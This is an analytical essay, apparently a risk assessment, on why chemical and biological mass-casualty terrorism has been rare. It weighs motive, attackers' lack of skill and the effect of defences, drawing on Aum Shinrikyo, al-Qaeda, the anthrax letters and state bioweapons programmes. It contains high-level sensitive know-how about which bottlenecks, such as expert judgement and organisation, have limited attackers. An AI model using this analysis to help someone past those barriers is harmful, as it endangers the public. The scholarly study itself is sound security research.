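If the FBI was right about Ivins, he faced almost none of the obstacles that stopped al-Qaeda. He had the training and the material, and he could do suspicious work in the laboratory where he worked. The attacks killed five people, which suggests that his intentions were the main limit on the death toll.

Leitenberg describes a similar chemical case, in which a Soviet weapons chemist, Leonid Rink, illegally kept a vial of an advanced nerve agent and passed it to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman. Here too, the material was far beyond anything ordinary plotters have made, and the aim was to kill one man. Binder similarly found that sophisticated biological work has occurred only in crimes involving insiders.

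The record of scientists who work with dangerous pathogens is only limited evidence that people able to kill thousands don't want to. Thousands of scientists have had access to these pathogens for decades, and none is known to have attempted a mass-casualty attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people had such access in each of the past 25 years. That makes 250,000 person-years without a mass-casualty attack, and by the rule of three the highest rate consistent with this is about one attack per 83,000 person-years. If a million people had the same ability, that rate would allow about 12 attacks a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the record covers too few people to show that.

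Scientists with access are also unusual in that employers vet them, colleagues watch them, and they have careers to lose. The vetting is imperfect. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. People who gained similar ability another way would face no vetting.

### The group with a city

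The Islamic State controlled Mosul for three years, collected taxes, and did not need to hide its workshops from the police. It therefore avoided most of the constraints that the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* attributes to working in secret. The group made a chemical weapon in Mosul, which suggests that the need for secrecy is an important obstacle for other groups.

Yet the weapon killed hardly anyone, so secrecy can't have been the only obstacle. Skill was still scarce, even in a city full of ordinary industry. The Islamic State also had less need of a chemical weapon than a small cell would, because it could kill many people more easily with guns. It showed that it was willing to do so in June 2014, when its fighters murdered well over 1,000 captured recruits near Camp Speicher, an Iraqi military base.

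Two powerful radioactive medical sources were also stored on the university campus in Mosul throughout the occupation, and the group never touched them. The Counter Extremism Project notes that Western intelligence agencies had feared a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. Leitenberg writes that the group did not know where the sources were. If so, it was luck that they went unused, and the group's inaction does not show whether it wanted to use them.

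Holding territory also exposes a group to attack. A coalition of governments could see where the Islamic State was, bombed its facilities and took the city back. This defence depends on the group holding territory, so it does nothing against a man working alone in a flat. The campaign also took three years, and the group used the weapons it had during that time.

Other movements have held territory and made no comparable effort. The Counter Extremism Project names Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, as one of the few groups that might manage an advanced weapon, because it is well organised and has state backing. Leitenberg expected in 2018 that neither Hezbollah nor Hamas would pursue such weapons. Such groups are more likely to lack motive than ability, for the strategic reasons Forest gives.

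None of these cases combined an insider's skill with al-Qaeda's intentions. Al-Qaeda tried to combine them by hiring scientists, and Aum by promoting its own members, but both ended up with people who could not do the job. They may have been unlucky in recruiting, or competent scientists may rarely join such groups. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because AI could supply some expertise to a group that no expert wants to join.

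## Testing the claim that few people want such attacks

Only two known efforts between 1990 and 2024, Aum Shinrikyo's and al-Qaeda's, were clearly serious attempts at a mass-casualty attack. The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone wants to kill 1,000 people. Most terrorism researchers believed something like this until the 1990s, and the attacks of September 2001 seemed to prove them wrong. The explanation is more plausible than those attacks made it seem, but it may be true only while the weapons are hard to make.

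### Terrorists who wanted an audience

The best-known version of this claim comes from Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), he argued that terrorists' power lies in spreading fear, which brings publicity for their cause, and that most have no interest in widespread destruction. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), he wrote that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". He thought this might explain why they had not used ordinary explosives to kill on a large scale and, along with the technical difficulties, why they had not used chemical or biological weapons. The point about explosives is stronger evidence for his view, because terrorists already had explosives and knew how to use them.

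Jenkins also doubted that a weapon able to destroy a city would get terrorists what they wanted. To change a government's policy permanently, they would have to keep up the threat indefinitely without anyone discovering or betraying them. If they won a homeland that way, its people would be exposed to retaliation. A hoax, or a minor attack on a nuclear plant, could bring much of the same publicity at far less risk.

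Jenkins (1985), in *The Future Course of International Terrorism*, described the restraints in more detail. Some terrorists think indiscriminate killing is immoral, because their enemy is the government and not the public. They also fear losing supporters, or provoking a crackdown that would destroy the group. A plan for mass murder can also divide a group, and a member who objects may betray the others. Chemical and biological weapons have a further drawback for people who use violence to send a message. Unlike a bombing, a poison or a disease may go on harming people after the attackers have made their point, and they can't stop it.

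Forest adds that an established group with entrenched leaders has more to lose, and that terrorists have very rarely planned an operation knowing that its success would destroy them. He also thinks the politics of most groups make them more likely to use a small chemical device than a contagious disease, which might spread across a region or the world. If he is right, strategic restraint is strongest for the weapons that could kill the most people.

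Part of Jenkins's claim is true by definition. In *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, Bale and Ackerman define terrorism as violence meant to influence an audience beyond its victims. By that definition, every terrorist wants people watching, and someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible isn't a terrorist. An assessor has to worry about that person too, so Bale and Ackerman included all violent non-state actors in their study.

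### The "new terrorism"

Jenkins was also generalising from the groups of his day. Miller points out in *Catastrophe Update* that none of the groups prominent in 1975, such as the IRA and Italy's Red Brigades, had killed in large numbers. In the 1990s some analysts argued that a more dangerous kind of terrorist was replacing them. Hoffman's article *Holy terror* described religious terrorists who believed their faith sanctioned violence and who defined their enemies very broadly. Tucker (2001) summarises the "new terrorists" of this literature as amateurs in loose networks who are more willing to cause mass casualties, then asks whether they are really new.

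Walter Laqueur became less confident over time that terrorists would avoid weapons of mass destruction. In 1977 he assumed that most existing groups would not use them. Laqueur (1996), in *Postmodern Terrorism*, still expected most terrorists to avoid them but thought that some "almost certainly" would not. By 1999 he wrote that whatever restraints had existed were disappearing.

Hoffman had become more sceptical by 2000, when he pointed out in a paper that terrorists had killed 571 Americans overseas in the 1980s but only 87 in the 1990s. Deaths inside the United States rose from 26 to 176, but the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 accounted for about 95% of the later figure. Fewer than 100 of the more than 9,000 incidents in RAND's records since 1968 showed any sign of a plan to use CBRN weapons, and even the most fanatical groups still relied on guns and bombs.

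A year later, in September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. RAND's *This Time It Is Different* (2001), a commentary from that month, argued that the old restraints had weakened because religious fanatics did not worry about alienating supporters. It noted that a national commission had warned in June 2000 that terrorists were seeking mass casualties in the United States. Hoffman's death counts could not have ruled out an attack this large, because death tolls from terrorism have such a heavy tail.

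In *The New Age of Terrorism*, Jenkins revised his maxim to say that many terrorists now want "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He suggests that long conflicts had brutalised terrorists and driven out the squeamish, that it now took higher death tolls to get news coverage, and that ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had displaced political aims. The change was less sudden than the two slogans imply. In 1985 he had already noted that ten major attacks had killed more than 1,000 people over 15 years, with over two thirds of the deaths in the last two years. But he still expected hundreds of deaths to remain the upper limit for the foreseeable future.

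The 1990s analysts were therefore right that some terrorists wanted mass casualties, but most of those terrorists did not turn to CBRN weapons. The September 11 hijackers used airliners. Brookings (2016) cites another attempt at comparable bloodshed, a plot to bomb aircraft leaving Heathrow that British police uncovered in the summer of 2006. Brookings also says that jihadists have long been interested in weapons of mass destruction, while the large majority of terrorist groups have shown no interest in them. Jenkins's original view may still describe that majority.

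The restraints have not vanished even among jihadists. Jenkins notes that the most fanatical of them still argue about how many Muslim bystanders they may kill and whether beheadings do their cause more harm than good. Religion is also not a reliable way to identify the dangerous groups. Dawson's (2024) review of research on whether religious terrorists kill more people, *Is Religious Terrorism More Dangerous?*, describes the role of their beliefs as much disputed. Forest cites research finding that ethnonationalist groups can be as indiscriminate as religious ones, because both draw a sharp line between their own people and everyone else. He looked for a link between this attitude and an interest in CBRN weapons, but found too few cases to establish one.

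The aftermath of the September 2001 attacks could teach a cautious planner that killing thousands is a poor strategy. Forest cites work by Max Abrahms and Karolina Lula, who concluded that Osama bin Laden had overestimated the chance of forcing concessions from the United States. Instead, al-Qaeda lost its haven in Afghanistan and many of its leaders. But the group had gone ahead with the attacks because its leaders expected a different result, and such losses deter only people who foresee them.

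### Plotters who changed weapons

The terrorists who wanted many deaths but used aircraft or bombs may never have considered other weapons. START's database allows a more direct test of whether plotters switch from CBRN to conventional weapons. Binder counts 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves are known to have abandoned, and confirms that 12 of them (37.5%) led to a conventional plot.

Their reasons are harder to establish. A plotter might switch because a bomb suits the purpose better, which would support the motive explanation, or because the first weapon was too hard to make, which would support the capability explanation. In 2016 a British couple planned an attack with ricin and then tried to make a bomb. The Sydney plotters of 2017 switched twice, since according to Binder they had dropped one chemical plan before they tried to bomb the airliner. They seem to have wanted to kill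 and to have chosen whatever method looked workable.

The 37.5% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all disappointed plotters who turn to bombs. Someone who drops a plan for poison and gives up violence leaves no record, while the earlier plan of someone who went on to make a bomb may come out at trial. That would make the true share lower. The true share could also be higher, because Binder has not shown that the plotters in the other 20 cases gave up violence, and an attacker who dies in a bombing may leave no record of an earlier plan. No database can count the people who briefly considered such a weapon and chose a gun instead, though they may be the most common case.

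Hoffman describes a much larger group that made a similar switch. In June 1990 the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, were short of ordinary arms and used chlorine against an army camp. The gas killed no soldiers, the army held the camp, and some of the gas may have blown back on the attackers. The Tigers later obtained plenty of conventional weapons, and when Hoffman wrote ten years afterwards they had not made a habit of using gas. They seem to have treated it as a stopgap, and Hoffman suggests they may also have feared losing support among Tamils and foreign sympathisers.

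The number of CBRN plots understates how many people want to kill on a large scale, because some of them choose other weapons. Preventing a CBRN attack also does not always save the intended victims, because the attackers may switch to another weapon. Binder raises the possibility that a government might do better not to discourage a CBRN plot if the plotters would otherwise turn to a bomb that was more likely to work or harder to detect.

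### Easy attacks and capable people

Terrorists seldom kill large numbers of people, even by simple means. If lack of skill were the whole explanation for the rarity of mass-casualty attacks, people who wanted many deaths but could not make a chemical or biological weapon would often use simpler means instead. In his 1985 paper, Jenkins reported that only 15–20% of terrorist incidents killed anyone, and two thirds of those killed one person. Of the thousands of incidents in the previous two decades, fewer than 1% killed ten or more. Hoffman found little more than a dozen terrorist attacks in the twentieth century that killed over 100 people. Of the more than 13,000 deadly attacks in the data Clauset and Woodard used, which run to 2007, one killed over 1,000.

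Jenkins concluded that killing large numbers of people must be either very hard or very rarely tried. The second explanation is more convincing for attacks that kill ten people, because a great many people have the means to kill that many. Few people therefore try to kill dozens outside wars, which supports Mueller's suspicion that officials overrate the threat. The comparison is less useful for attacks that kill 1,000. The hijackings of 2001 took 19 men, months of preparation and pilot training, so an attack on that scale was hard even without an exotic weapon. The police also stop some simple plots. The rarity of large conventional attacks therefore reflects all three factors in the formula, although skill must matter much less than for CBRN weapons.

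Some attackers have also had access to more dangerous materials than they chose to use. Binder describes a criminal organisation that released an irritant chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017, although it had access to a considerably more dangerous substance through a company it ran. It probably held back because its aims were ordinary criminal ones, which mass murder would not have served.

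People with scientific training are a better test, since they face fewer technical obstacles. Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens have a clean record, but they are a small and closely watched group. START's database covers a wider population, listing 541 people who have used or sought CBRN weapons since 1932. Education level is known for only 148 of them, of whom 54 had some postgraduate education. Medicine and pharmacology were the most common backgrounds, but degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering were also prominent.

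So the record does include educated people, but very few. If the other 393 had the same proportion of postgraduates, the total would be about 200, or roughly two a year worldwide. That estimate is probably too high, because reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one. Many of the 541 were criminals targeting a particular victim, and Binder notes that the "disgruntled scientist" who worries counterterrorism officials is more common in crime than in terrorism.

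It is less clear why trained people so rarely turn to violence. Years of study and a career may weed out or restrain those who might, or violent people may be equally rare in every occupation.

### If the weapons were easier

The main objection to the argument from motive is that all this evidence comes from a period when these weapons were hard to make, and people seldom attempt what they think is impossible. In any database, a person who would like to kill thousands but sees no way to do it will look the same as a person who has no such wish.

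Jenkins thought in 1977 that the people who most wanted to commit mass murder were disturbed individuals, who were also the least able to get a nuclear weapon. Either they would have to become far more capable, or the task would have to become much easier.

A simple model makes the objection more precise. Suppose that a group will try to build a weapon if and only if *pV > C*. *p* is the chance of success as the group sees it, *V* is how much more the group would value the result than what it could achieve with bombs, and *C* is the money, time and risk of discovery involved, measured on the same scale as *V*. For a movement that hopes to govern the people it would be killing, *V* is negative, so it won't try however high *p* is. For an apocalyptic cult, *V* might be 20 times *C*. If the cult thinks it has a 1% chance, *pV* is only a fifth of *C*, and it doesn't try. At 10%, *pV* is twice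 *C*, and it tries. Neither group tries to build the weapon at first, so their records are identical until it becomes easier to build.

In this model, a group's decision to attempt an attack depends on how easy it thinks the weapon is to make. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simply they could be made. This is one man's account, but he helped to lead one of the only two groups known to have made a serious attempt. Al-Qaeda did not find the weapons easy to make, so a false belief that they are easy can raise the attempt rate without raising the chance of success.

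A low attempt rate is reassuring only if it stays low when the weapon gets easier, because a rise in attempts can change a forecast a lot. In the first table's imagined world where few people try, one serious attempt begins every 40 years. The weapon has an 80% chance of working and the authorities stop half of the attempts, which leaves one successful attack a century. Making the weapon certain to work raises that rate by only a quarter, to one attack every 80 years. If the easier weapon also brings five times as many attempts, there is an attack about every 16 years.

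Forest asked whether strategic restraint would keep most groups away even from an easy weapon. The evidence is mixed. The Tokyo subway attack showed that a private group could make nerve agent, yet Hoffman found no copycat attacks in the following five years. He quotes Jenkins, who observed that criminals and terrorists had quickly imitated earlier innovations such as airline hijackings and political kidnappings. The absence of copycats looks like a lack of interest, but other groups may have concluded that the weapon was not worth the trouble, since a very rich group had killed only about a dozen people with it.

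Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in 2007, and the Islamic State used it again from 2014. Chlorine requires much less skill than nerve agent, which fits the idea that easier weapons bring more attempts. But these groups were already killing many people with bombs, so their example can't show that an easier weapon would draw in people who were not yet violent.

Instructions alone seem to have had little effect. Forest reports that a manual for a crude chemical device began to appear on al-Qaeda websites in late 2005, and that by 2012 the authorities had not found a single such device. In Binder's data, the number of plots that never became attacks rose fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005 and then dropped sharply. If instructions attracted plotters, we would expect a rise after 2005. But Binder thinks these swings follow changes in enforcement, and a manual may not make a weapon much easier to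 build for a reader without practical skill. The manual's release is therefore a weak test of what would happen if the weapon really became easier to build.

The attempt rate could also rise even if attacks became no easier. Forest suggests that a group might drop its restraint if a government used such weapons against its people, if a rival group had used them successfully, or if it was losing influence and desperate for attention. So an increase in plots after a technical advance would not prove that the advance caused it.

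### How to measure the response

Mass-casualty attempts are too rare to show whether they become more common when weapons are easier to obtain. At a rate of two attempts in 35 years, there would be a 56% chance of a decade with none. If the rate doubled, that chance would still be 32%, so a decade without an attempt would be very weak evidence that the rate had not risen.

Counting CBRN plots and attacks of every size would give a faster answer. If ten a year were normal and they were independent, a year with 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 years. But one group can be responsible for many plots and attacks, so counting new groups and individuals would be better. Most of these plots are also far less ambitious than a mass-casualty attack, and many take years to become public. A rise would be an early sign that more people were interested in such weapons, but it would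 not show how many wanted to kill thousands.

The count of CBRN plots also needs to be compared with the count of gun and bomb plots in the same countries. If both doubled, terrorism in general would have grown, or the police would have become better at finding it. A rise in the CBRN share of plots would be stronger evidence, especially if it came mainly in the types of weapon that had become easier and followed that change.

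Asking plotters why they chose their weapons could separate the two kinds of group in the model. Binder recommends more research on why people choose CBRN weapons over conventional ones, though START has not interviewed offenders itself because of cost and ethical difficulties. It might be most useful to ask people convicted of ordinary bomb and gun plots whether they ever considered a chemical or biological weapon, and why they decided against it. Someone who says it would have disgraced the cause would probably not be tempted by an easier weapon, but someone who says it looked too difficult might be. Prisoners have reasons to make themselves look better, so researchers would need to check their answers against messages and search histories from before the arrest.

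## Testing the claim that attackers lacked the ability

A plotter who gives up on a chemical or biological weapon because it looks too difficult may well be right. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both worked on biological weapons, and neither is known to have made one. The difficulty has several parts. A group needs information about what to do, the hands-on skill to do it, materials, equipment and money. It also needs members who cooperate and admit mistakes, enough secrecy to avoid arrest, and time to try again.

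Lacking any one of these can be enough to stop a group, so the chances of having each one multiply. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of finding the skill it needs, a 50% chance of getting the materials and a 20% chance of organising the work well, and that everything else is in place. Its chance of producing a working weapon is 1%, the same as in the imagined world where ability is scarce. Guaranteeing the skill would raise that chance to 10%, while guaranteeing good organisation would raise it to only 5% and guaranteeing the materials to only 2%. Skill is the biggest constraint in this example, but a group that had it would still have a 90% chance of failing.

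Real obstacles overlap more than this. A trained recruit may also know which equipment to buy, and the need for secrecy makes almost everything else harder.

### What the failed groups had

If a group had plenty of something, a lack of it can't explain the group's failure, so the best-known failures narrow the list of what attackers may have lacked. A question mark follows each doubtful entry.

| | Aum's biological work | Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan | Al-Abud network | Islamic State |
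|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Ample | Some | Yes | Ample |
| Time | Over three years | About two years (?) | About a year | About three years |
| Freedom from the authorities | Mostly | Until the invasion | No | No police, but air strikes |
| Materials | Equipment, but probably not the right bacteria | No usable pathogen (?) | Chemicals | Industrial chemicals |
| Organisation | Poor | Unclear | Unclear | Able to run a city |
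| Relevant skill | Poor | Poor | Poor | Scarce |

The only shortage common to all four groups was relevant skill. This finding is partly circular, because observers judge the al-Abud network's chemists incompetent mainly from what they produced. The conclusion is better supported for Aum and al-Qaeda, where the men in charge had documented training in the wrong subject or at too low a level.

The table also covers only organised groups. A lone attacker with little money and a small flat may lack everything, in which case removing one shortage would help them very little.

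### Skill that nobody can write down

The American scholars Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel have done the most to explain why skill is so scarce when so much of the science is published. They argue that threat assessments count equipment and published instructions, which are easy to count, and neglect tacit knowledge. According to Patel's write-up of a 2013 talk, Vogel complained that analysts inside and outside government take too technical a view of bioweapons.

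Jonathan Tucker's *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011) distinguishes between personal and communal tacit knowledge. A person gains personal tacit knowledge through long practice or an apprenticeship with someone who already has it. Communal tacit knowledge exists only in a team of specialists, none of whom could do the whole job alone. It is harder to transfer because a new laboratory has to recreate the team's way of working as well as its methods. Both kinds fade if people stop using them. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* also stresses mentorship, because delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and sense memory.

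Vogel studied the scientists who announced in 2002 that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The team relied on skills developed over years, and other people could not repeat one part of the work without knowing tricks and sensory cues that the written methods did not convey.

Organisations outside biology can also struggle to repeat their own technical work. In the early 2000s the US government tried to reproduce a foam material used in its Trident missile warheads. It had made the material before, and it had money and no need to hide, but specialists had retired and the work ran into trouble and rising costs. The historian Alex Spelling retells this episode in the scholarly debate *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

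The most telling case comes from the Soviet anthrax programme. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff were not novices and had the full support of the Soviet state, but they could not make the weapon from these materials. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, and the result differed from the original design.

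### Programmes with money and trained staff

The Soviet transfer fits a larger pattern described in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), which argues that success depends on how leaders organise and manage the work as well as on information and expertise. Her 2014 book of the same title, the subject of the roundtable, compares Aum's programme with those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa.

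In almost three decades, the American programme acquired research, production and testing facilities, but never a weapon that suited the armed forces. Nobody managed the whole effort, officials reorganised it several times, and it had no champion to defend its budget, so projects kept stopping and starting.

The Soviet programme began about 20 years before the American one, yet by the 1960s it had achieved only about as much. After the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union continued in secret and on a much larger scale. Distance and secrecy separated the facilities, service branches competed, political supervisors interfered, and some staff faked results. The programme still produced enormous quantities of weapons based on known diseases. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, it spent its last two decades trying to make weapons from genetically engineered agents and failed.

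Iraq started with a reasonable scientific base, but the government replaced many of its professional scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's scientists were almost completely free of political control, and in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account the director used that freedom for personal gain. The degree of political control was not enough to explain the results in either country, so she prefers to look at the combination of causes.

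The theory may be too flexible, because if both control and freedom can ruin a programme, almost any failure fits it. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, suggested a table comparing all the programmes on each cause, which would at least make the theory easier to test. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that such a table might oversimplify how the causes interact. Montgomery also wondered how a Soviet programme with so many problems had produced anything useful.

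Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, made the more serious objection that the book never settles what counts as success. An army wants a weapon with predictable effects that won't harm its own troops, while a group that wants only to kill many people has lower standards. Hymans pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product, and that a weapon has to include a means of delivery. That answers the question of definition, but Hymans's standard is more useful to an assessor counting deaths. The leak is still poor evidence about small groups, because the material came from a state programme with decades of work behind it.

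Another difficulty is that many governments may not have tried very hard. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, by Cross and Carus, counts about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Cross and Carus attribute the general lack of interest mainly to the weapons' limited military use, and less to technical difficulty or moral disapproval. Most programmes after the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination. A small office that set out to poison dissidents was not attempting mass killing, so it should not be counted as having failed at it. Hymans makes the same point about South Africa, whose programme supplied poisons that death squads used extensively, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the programme as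 a failure.

In the history of state programmes, as in the terrorism data, lack of ability is therefore hard to separate from lack of demand. The clearest evidence comes from the two governments that invested most. Both eventually got weapons, but at great expense and more slowly than their resources would suggest.

### Are states a fair comparison?

If the Soviet Union struggled despite having tens of thousands of employees, a dozen amateurs should do worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article supports this inference. She found that the same organisational problems held back small programmes and that secrecy made them worse. In the roundtable, she added that Aum, with its wealth and stable surroundings, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Groups at war or on the run would face further obstacles. Philip Egert, another reviewer, suggested that an unreliable electricity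 supply could be one.

But some of the obstacles states faced came from their size. A small group has no rival ministries or distant factories, and it does not need a stockpile or a weapon that soldiers can use repeatedly. Montgomery distinguishes between creating knowledge and preserving it for a later generation, and a group planning one attack needs only to create it.

On this reasoning, the work at Stepnogorsk took five years because it had to be moved from another site, and a group working in one place would avoid that delay. That is true only if the group develops the method itself. A group following somebody else's published instructions would face the same problem as the Stepnogorsk staff, with less training and no visiting experts. So the comparison with states is more valid for the transfer of skill than for the problems of bureaucracy.

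### The people who have tried

START's database of individuals is more direct evidence because it covers the people an assessor is worried about. Binder concludes that they generally lack the relevant skill, and he says the same of most of the ideologically motivated people who carried out an attack.

The education data are too thin to establish this. START does not know the education of 393 of the 541 people, or 73%. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education, 38 had a high-school education and five had not finished high school. The share of all 541 with postgraduate education could therefore be anything from 10% to 83%. Among those whose education is known, 36% had some postgraduate education and 71% had at least started university, so these people look well educated, if anything. That impression is also unreliable, because reporters tend to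 mention doctorates.

Binder attributes the gaps to START's reliance on public sources. Newspapers often depend on officials, who have little interest in a defendant's biography, and privacy rules protect the most useful documents, such as the reports courts receive before sentencing. Information about prior experience with chemical or biological materials has similar gaps. These gaps may not be filled soon. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) reports that the US government stopped funding the project in 2024, and that the team still collects data but no longer has the resources to maintain the database.

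Binder's conclusion must therefore rest more on what people did than on their qualifications. The evidence about what they did is stronger, since most of the attacks were crude and the biological attacks that weren't crude were crimes by insiders. Even among the twelve criminals whose plots each killed five or more people, only one is known to have had an advanced education.

Two features of the database could make attackers look less able than they are. It leaves out anyone the authorities never identified, and skilled attackers may be harder to identify. It also gives every known member of a group equal weight, whether driver or chemist. Nearly half of the 541 belonged to formal groups, and a group may need only a few specialists. If one plotter in 20 had the right training, the typical plotter would have none, but a group of 20 chosen at random would still include at least one trained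 member 64% of the time.

### The argument that inexperience is a weak barrier

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the need for tacit knowledge will keep protecting people from attacks. In Tucker's account, one side expected "de-skilling", in which automation and commercial kits gradually reduce the skill a technique requires. Several standard genetic techniques had already become simple enough for undergraduates and some high-school students. But each was one step in a longer process, and the hardest steps had changed much less. Tucker also cites the historian Helen Anne Curry, who studied claims made between 1925 and 1955 that radiation and chemicals would soon let amateur gardeners breed new plants. The methods yielded new roses and orchids, but amateurs never took them over.

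In October 2026 *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, restated the case against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. The scientists, who have about 60 years of laboratory work between them, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in order and recognise common faults takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a fault that nobody has documented takes years.

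The first of these abilities are common. The United States awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Amateurs have set up community laboratories. Jia and colleagues add that training materials are widely available and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

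Tucker used the same competition to support a more cautious view. In 2010, 118 teams took part, and many had trouble making biological parts that worked reliably. The two accounts are compatible, because students can learn to carry out the work quite quickly and still not know what to do when the result is wrong.

### Routine work and expert judgement

Much of the dispute arises because the sources discuss different tasks. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, and the Stepnogorsk case involves the kind of adaptation that they say takes months to years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not deny that students learn basic techniques, but she objects to assessments that stop at the laboratory bench, because turning a biological agent into a weapon involves further stages that each require different skills. SecureBio's piece is about novices completing laboratory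 procedures.

Whether a very harmful result requires expert judgement is still disputed. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Their figures on degrees and student competitions show how many people have basic skills, but not what those skills are enough to do, so they don't bear on this claim. If the claim is right, the long struggles of state programmes are mostly irrelevant, because those programmes were attempting something harder than an attacker needs.

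The men who ran Aum's and al-Qaeda's biological programmes presumably had basic laboratory skills, but both programmes failed. This suggests that basic skills are not enough, but the evidence is weak because bad management and a shortage of suitable material also held the programmes back.

At the 2022 rate, American universities would award about 1.3 million biology degrees in ten years. If basic skills were enough for a mass-casualty attack, a very large number of people could already have carried one out, yet none is known to have done so. The main reason would then have to be that hardly any of them wanted to, though defences and luck may have helped. SecureBio's argument, if correct, therefore weakens the capability explanation and strengthens the motive explanation. If it is wrong and an attack requires expert judgement, the absence of attacks by these graduates is much weaker evidence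 about motive, because most of them could not have carried one out anyway.

Trials of AI assistance can test part of this claim, but a novice who fails with AI's help may have received wrong advice, so the failure does not necessarily show the limits of written advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models in a 2025 trial often gave the novices wrong advice.

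### The abilities in short supply

The evidence of scarcity is strongest for expert judgement, meaning the ability to adapt a method and work out why it has failed. Stepnogorsk lacked it until the visitors came, Aum and al-Qaeda lacked it too, and SecureBio's scientists agree that it takes years to acquire. Basic technique is much easier to acquire, at least for people who can get some training. The evidence that expert judgement is scarce is stronger for biological weapons than for chemical ones, because Aum had a competent chemist and the Islamic State found at least one specialist.

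Some well-funded attackers still lacked effective organisation. Aum and the Iraqi government both chose staff for loyalty, and people in their programmes did not report bad news. Rosenau's argument about cults suggests that this weakness is partly due to the kinds of groups that want these weapons. Organisation matters less for a lone attacker, who has no staff to manage, though working alone also means having no one to ask for help.

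Money and written information seem to have been the least scarce resources for attackers. Groups with both still failed. However, a poor lone attacker might be short of money, and accurate advice for a particular problem is harder to find than a general description.

Materials, secrecy and time are harder to rank because defences affect all three. For example, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that export controls can force a secret programme to buy equipment from whoever will sell it. The equipment may be incompatible or unsuitable, and staff then have to do extra research to make it work.

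## Testing the claim that defences work

The authorities may have caused some of what looks like a lack of ability among attackers, though people have long disagreed about how much. Carafano and Zuckerman (2011), in *40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote that the absence of a large attack on the United States since 2001 "truly speaks to the country's counterterrorism successes". Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* took the same absence as a sign of al-Qaeda's weakness, arguing that the group had not managed to shoot up a shopping mall or set off a truck bomb, so it was unlikely to manage anything harder.

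The rarity of attacks alone cannot show whether defences work or attackers lacked capability, because years without an attack are equally likely under either explanation. An assessor has to look at how defences affected particular plots.

### The kinds of defence

Most defences act mainly on one of the formula's three factors, though some act on more. Public health lowers the chance that a working weapon, once used, kills 1,000 people. The formula does not include this chance.

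| Defence | How it works | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Policing and intelligence | Officers find plots and arrest the plotters | Chance that nobody stops it |
| Control of materials | Governments guard, remove or license dangerous materials | Chance that the weapon works |
| Laboratory security | Laboratories vet staff and limit access | Chance that the weapon works |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers check orders and customers | Chance that the weapon works |
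| Public health | Doctors detect an outbreak and treat victims | Chance that the weapon kills 1,000 people |
| Treaties | Governments agree to destroy their stocks and outlaw private work | Chance that the weapon works |
| Deterrence | Attackers expect punishment or failure | Attempt rate |

AI companies' own safeguards are a recent addition to this list.

These defences have very different records. Policing has the longest record, although INTERPOL's *Scaling global defence against some of the world's most dangerous materials* notes that CBRN cases require technical skills that other crimes do not. Laboratory security has probably failed seriously at least once, since the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was probably an insider.

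Treaties bind governments, so they affect terrorists only indirectly. By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, which leaves less for anyone to steal. Destroying stockpiles does not stop a group from making its own weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

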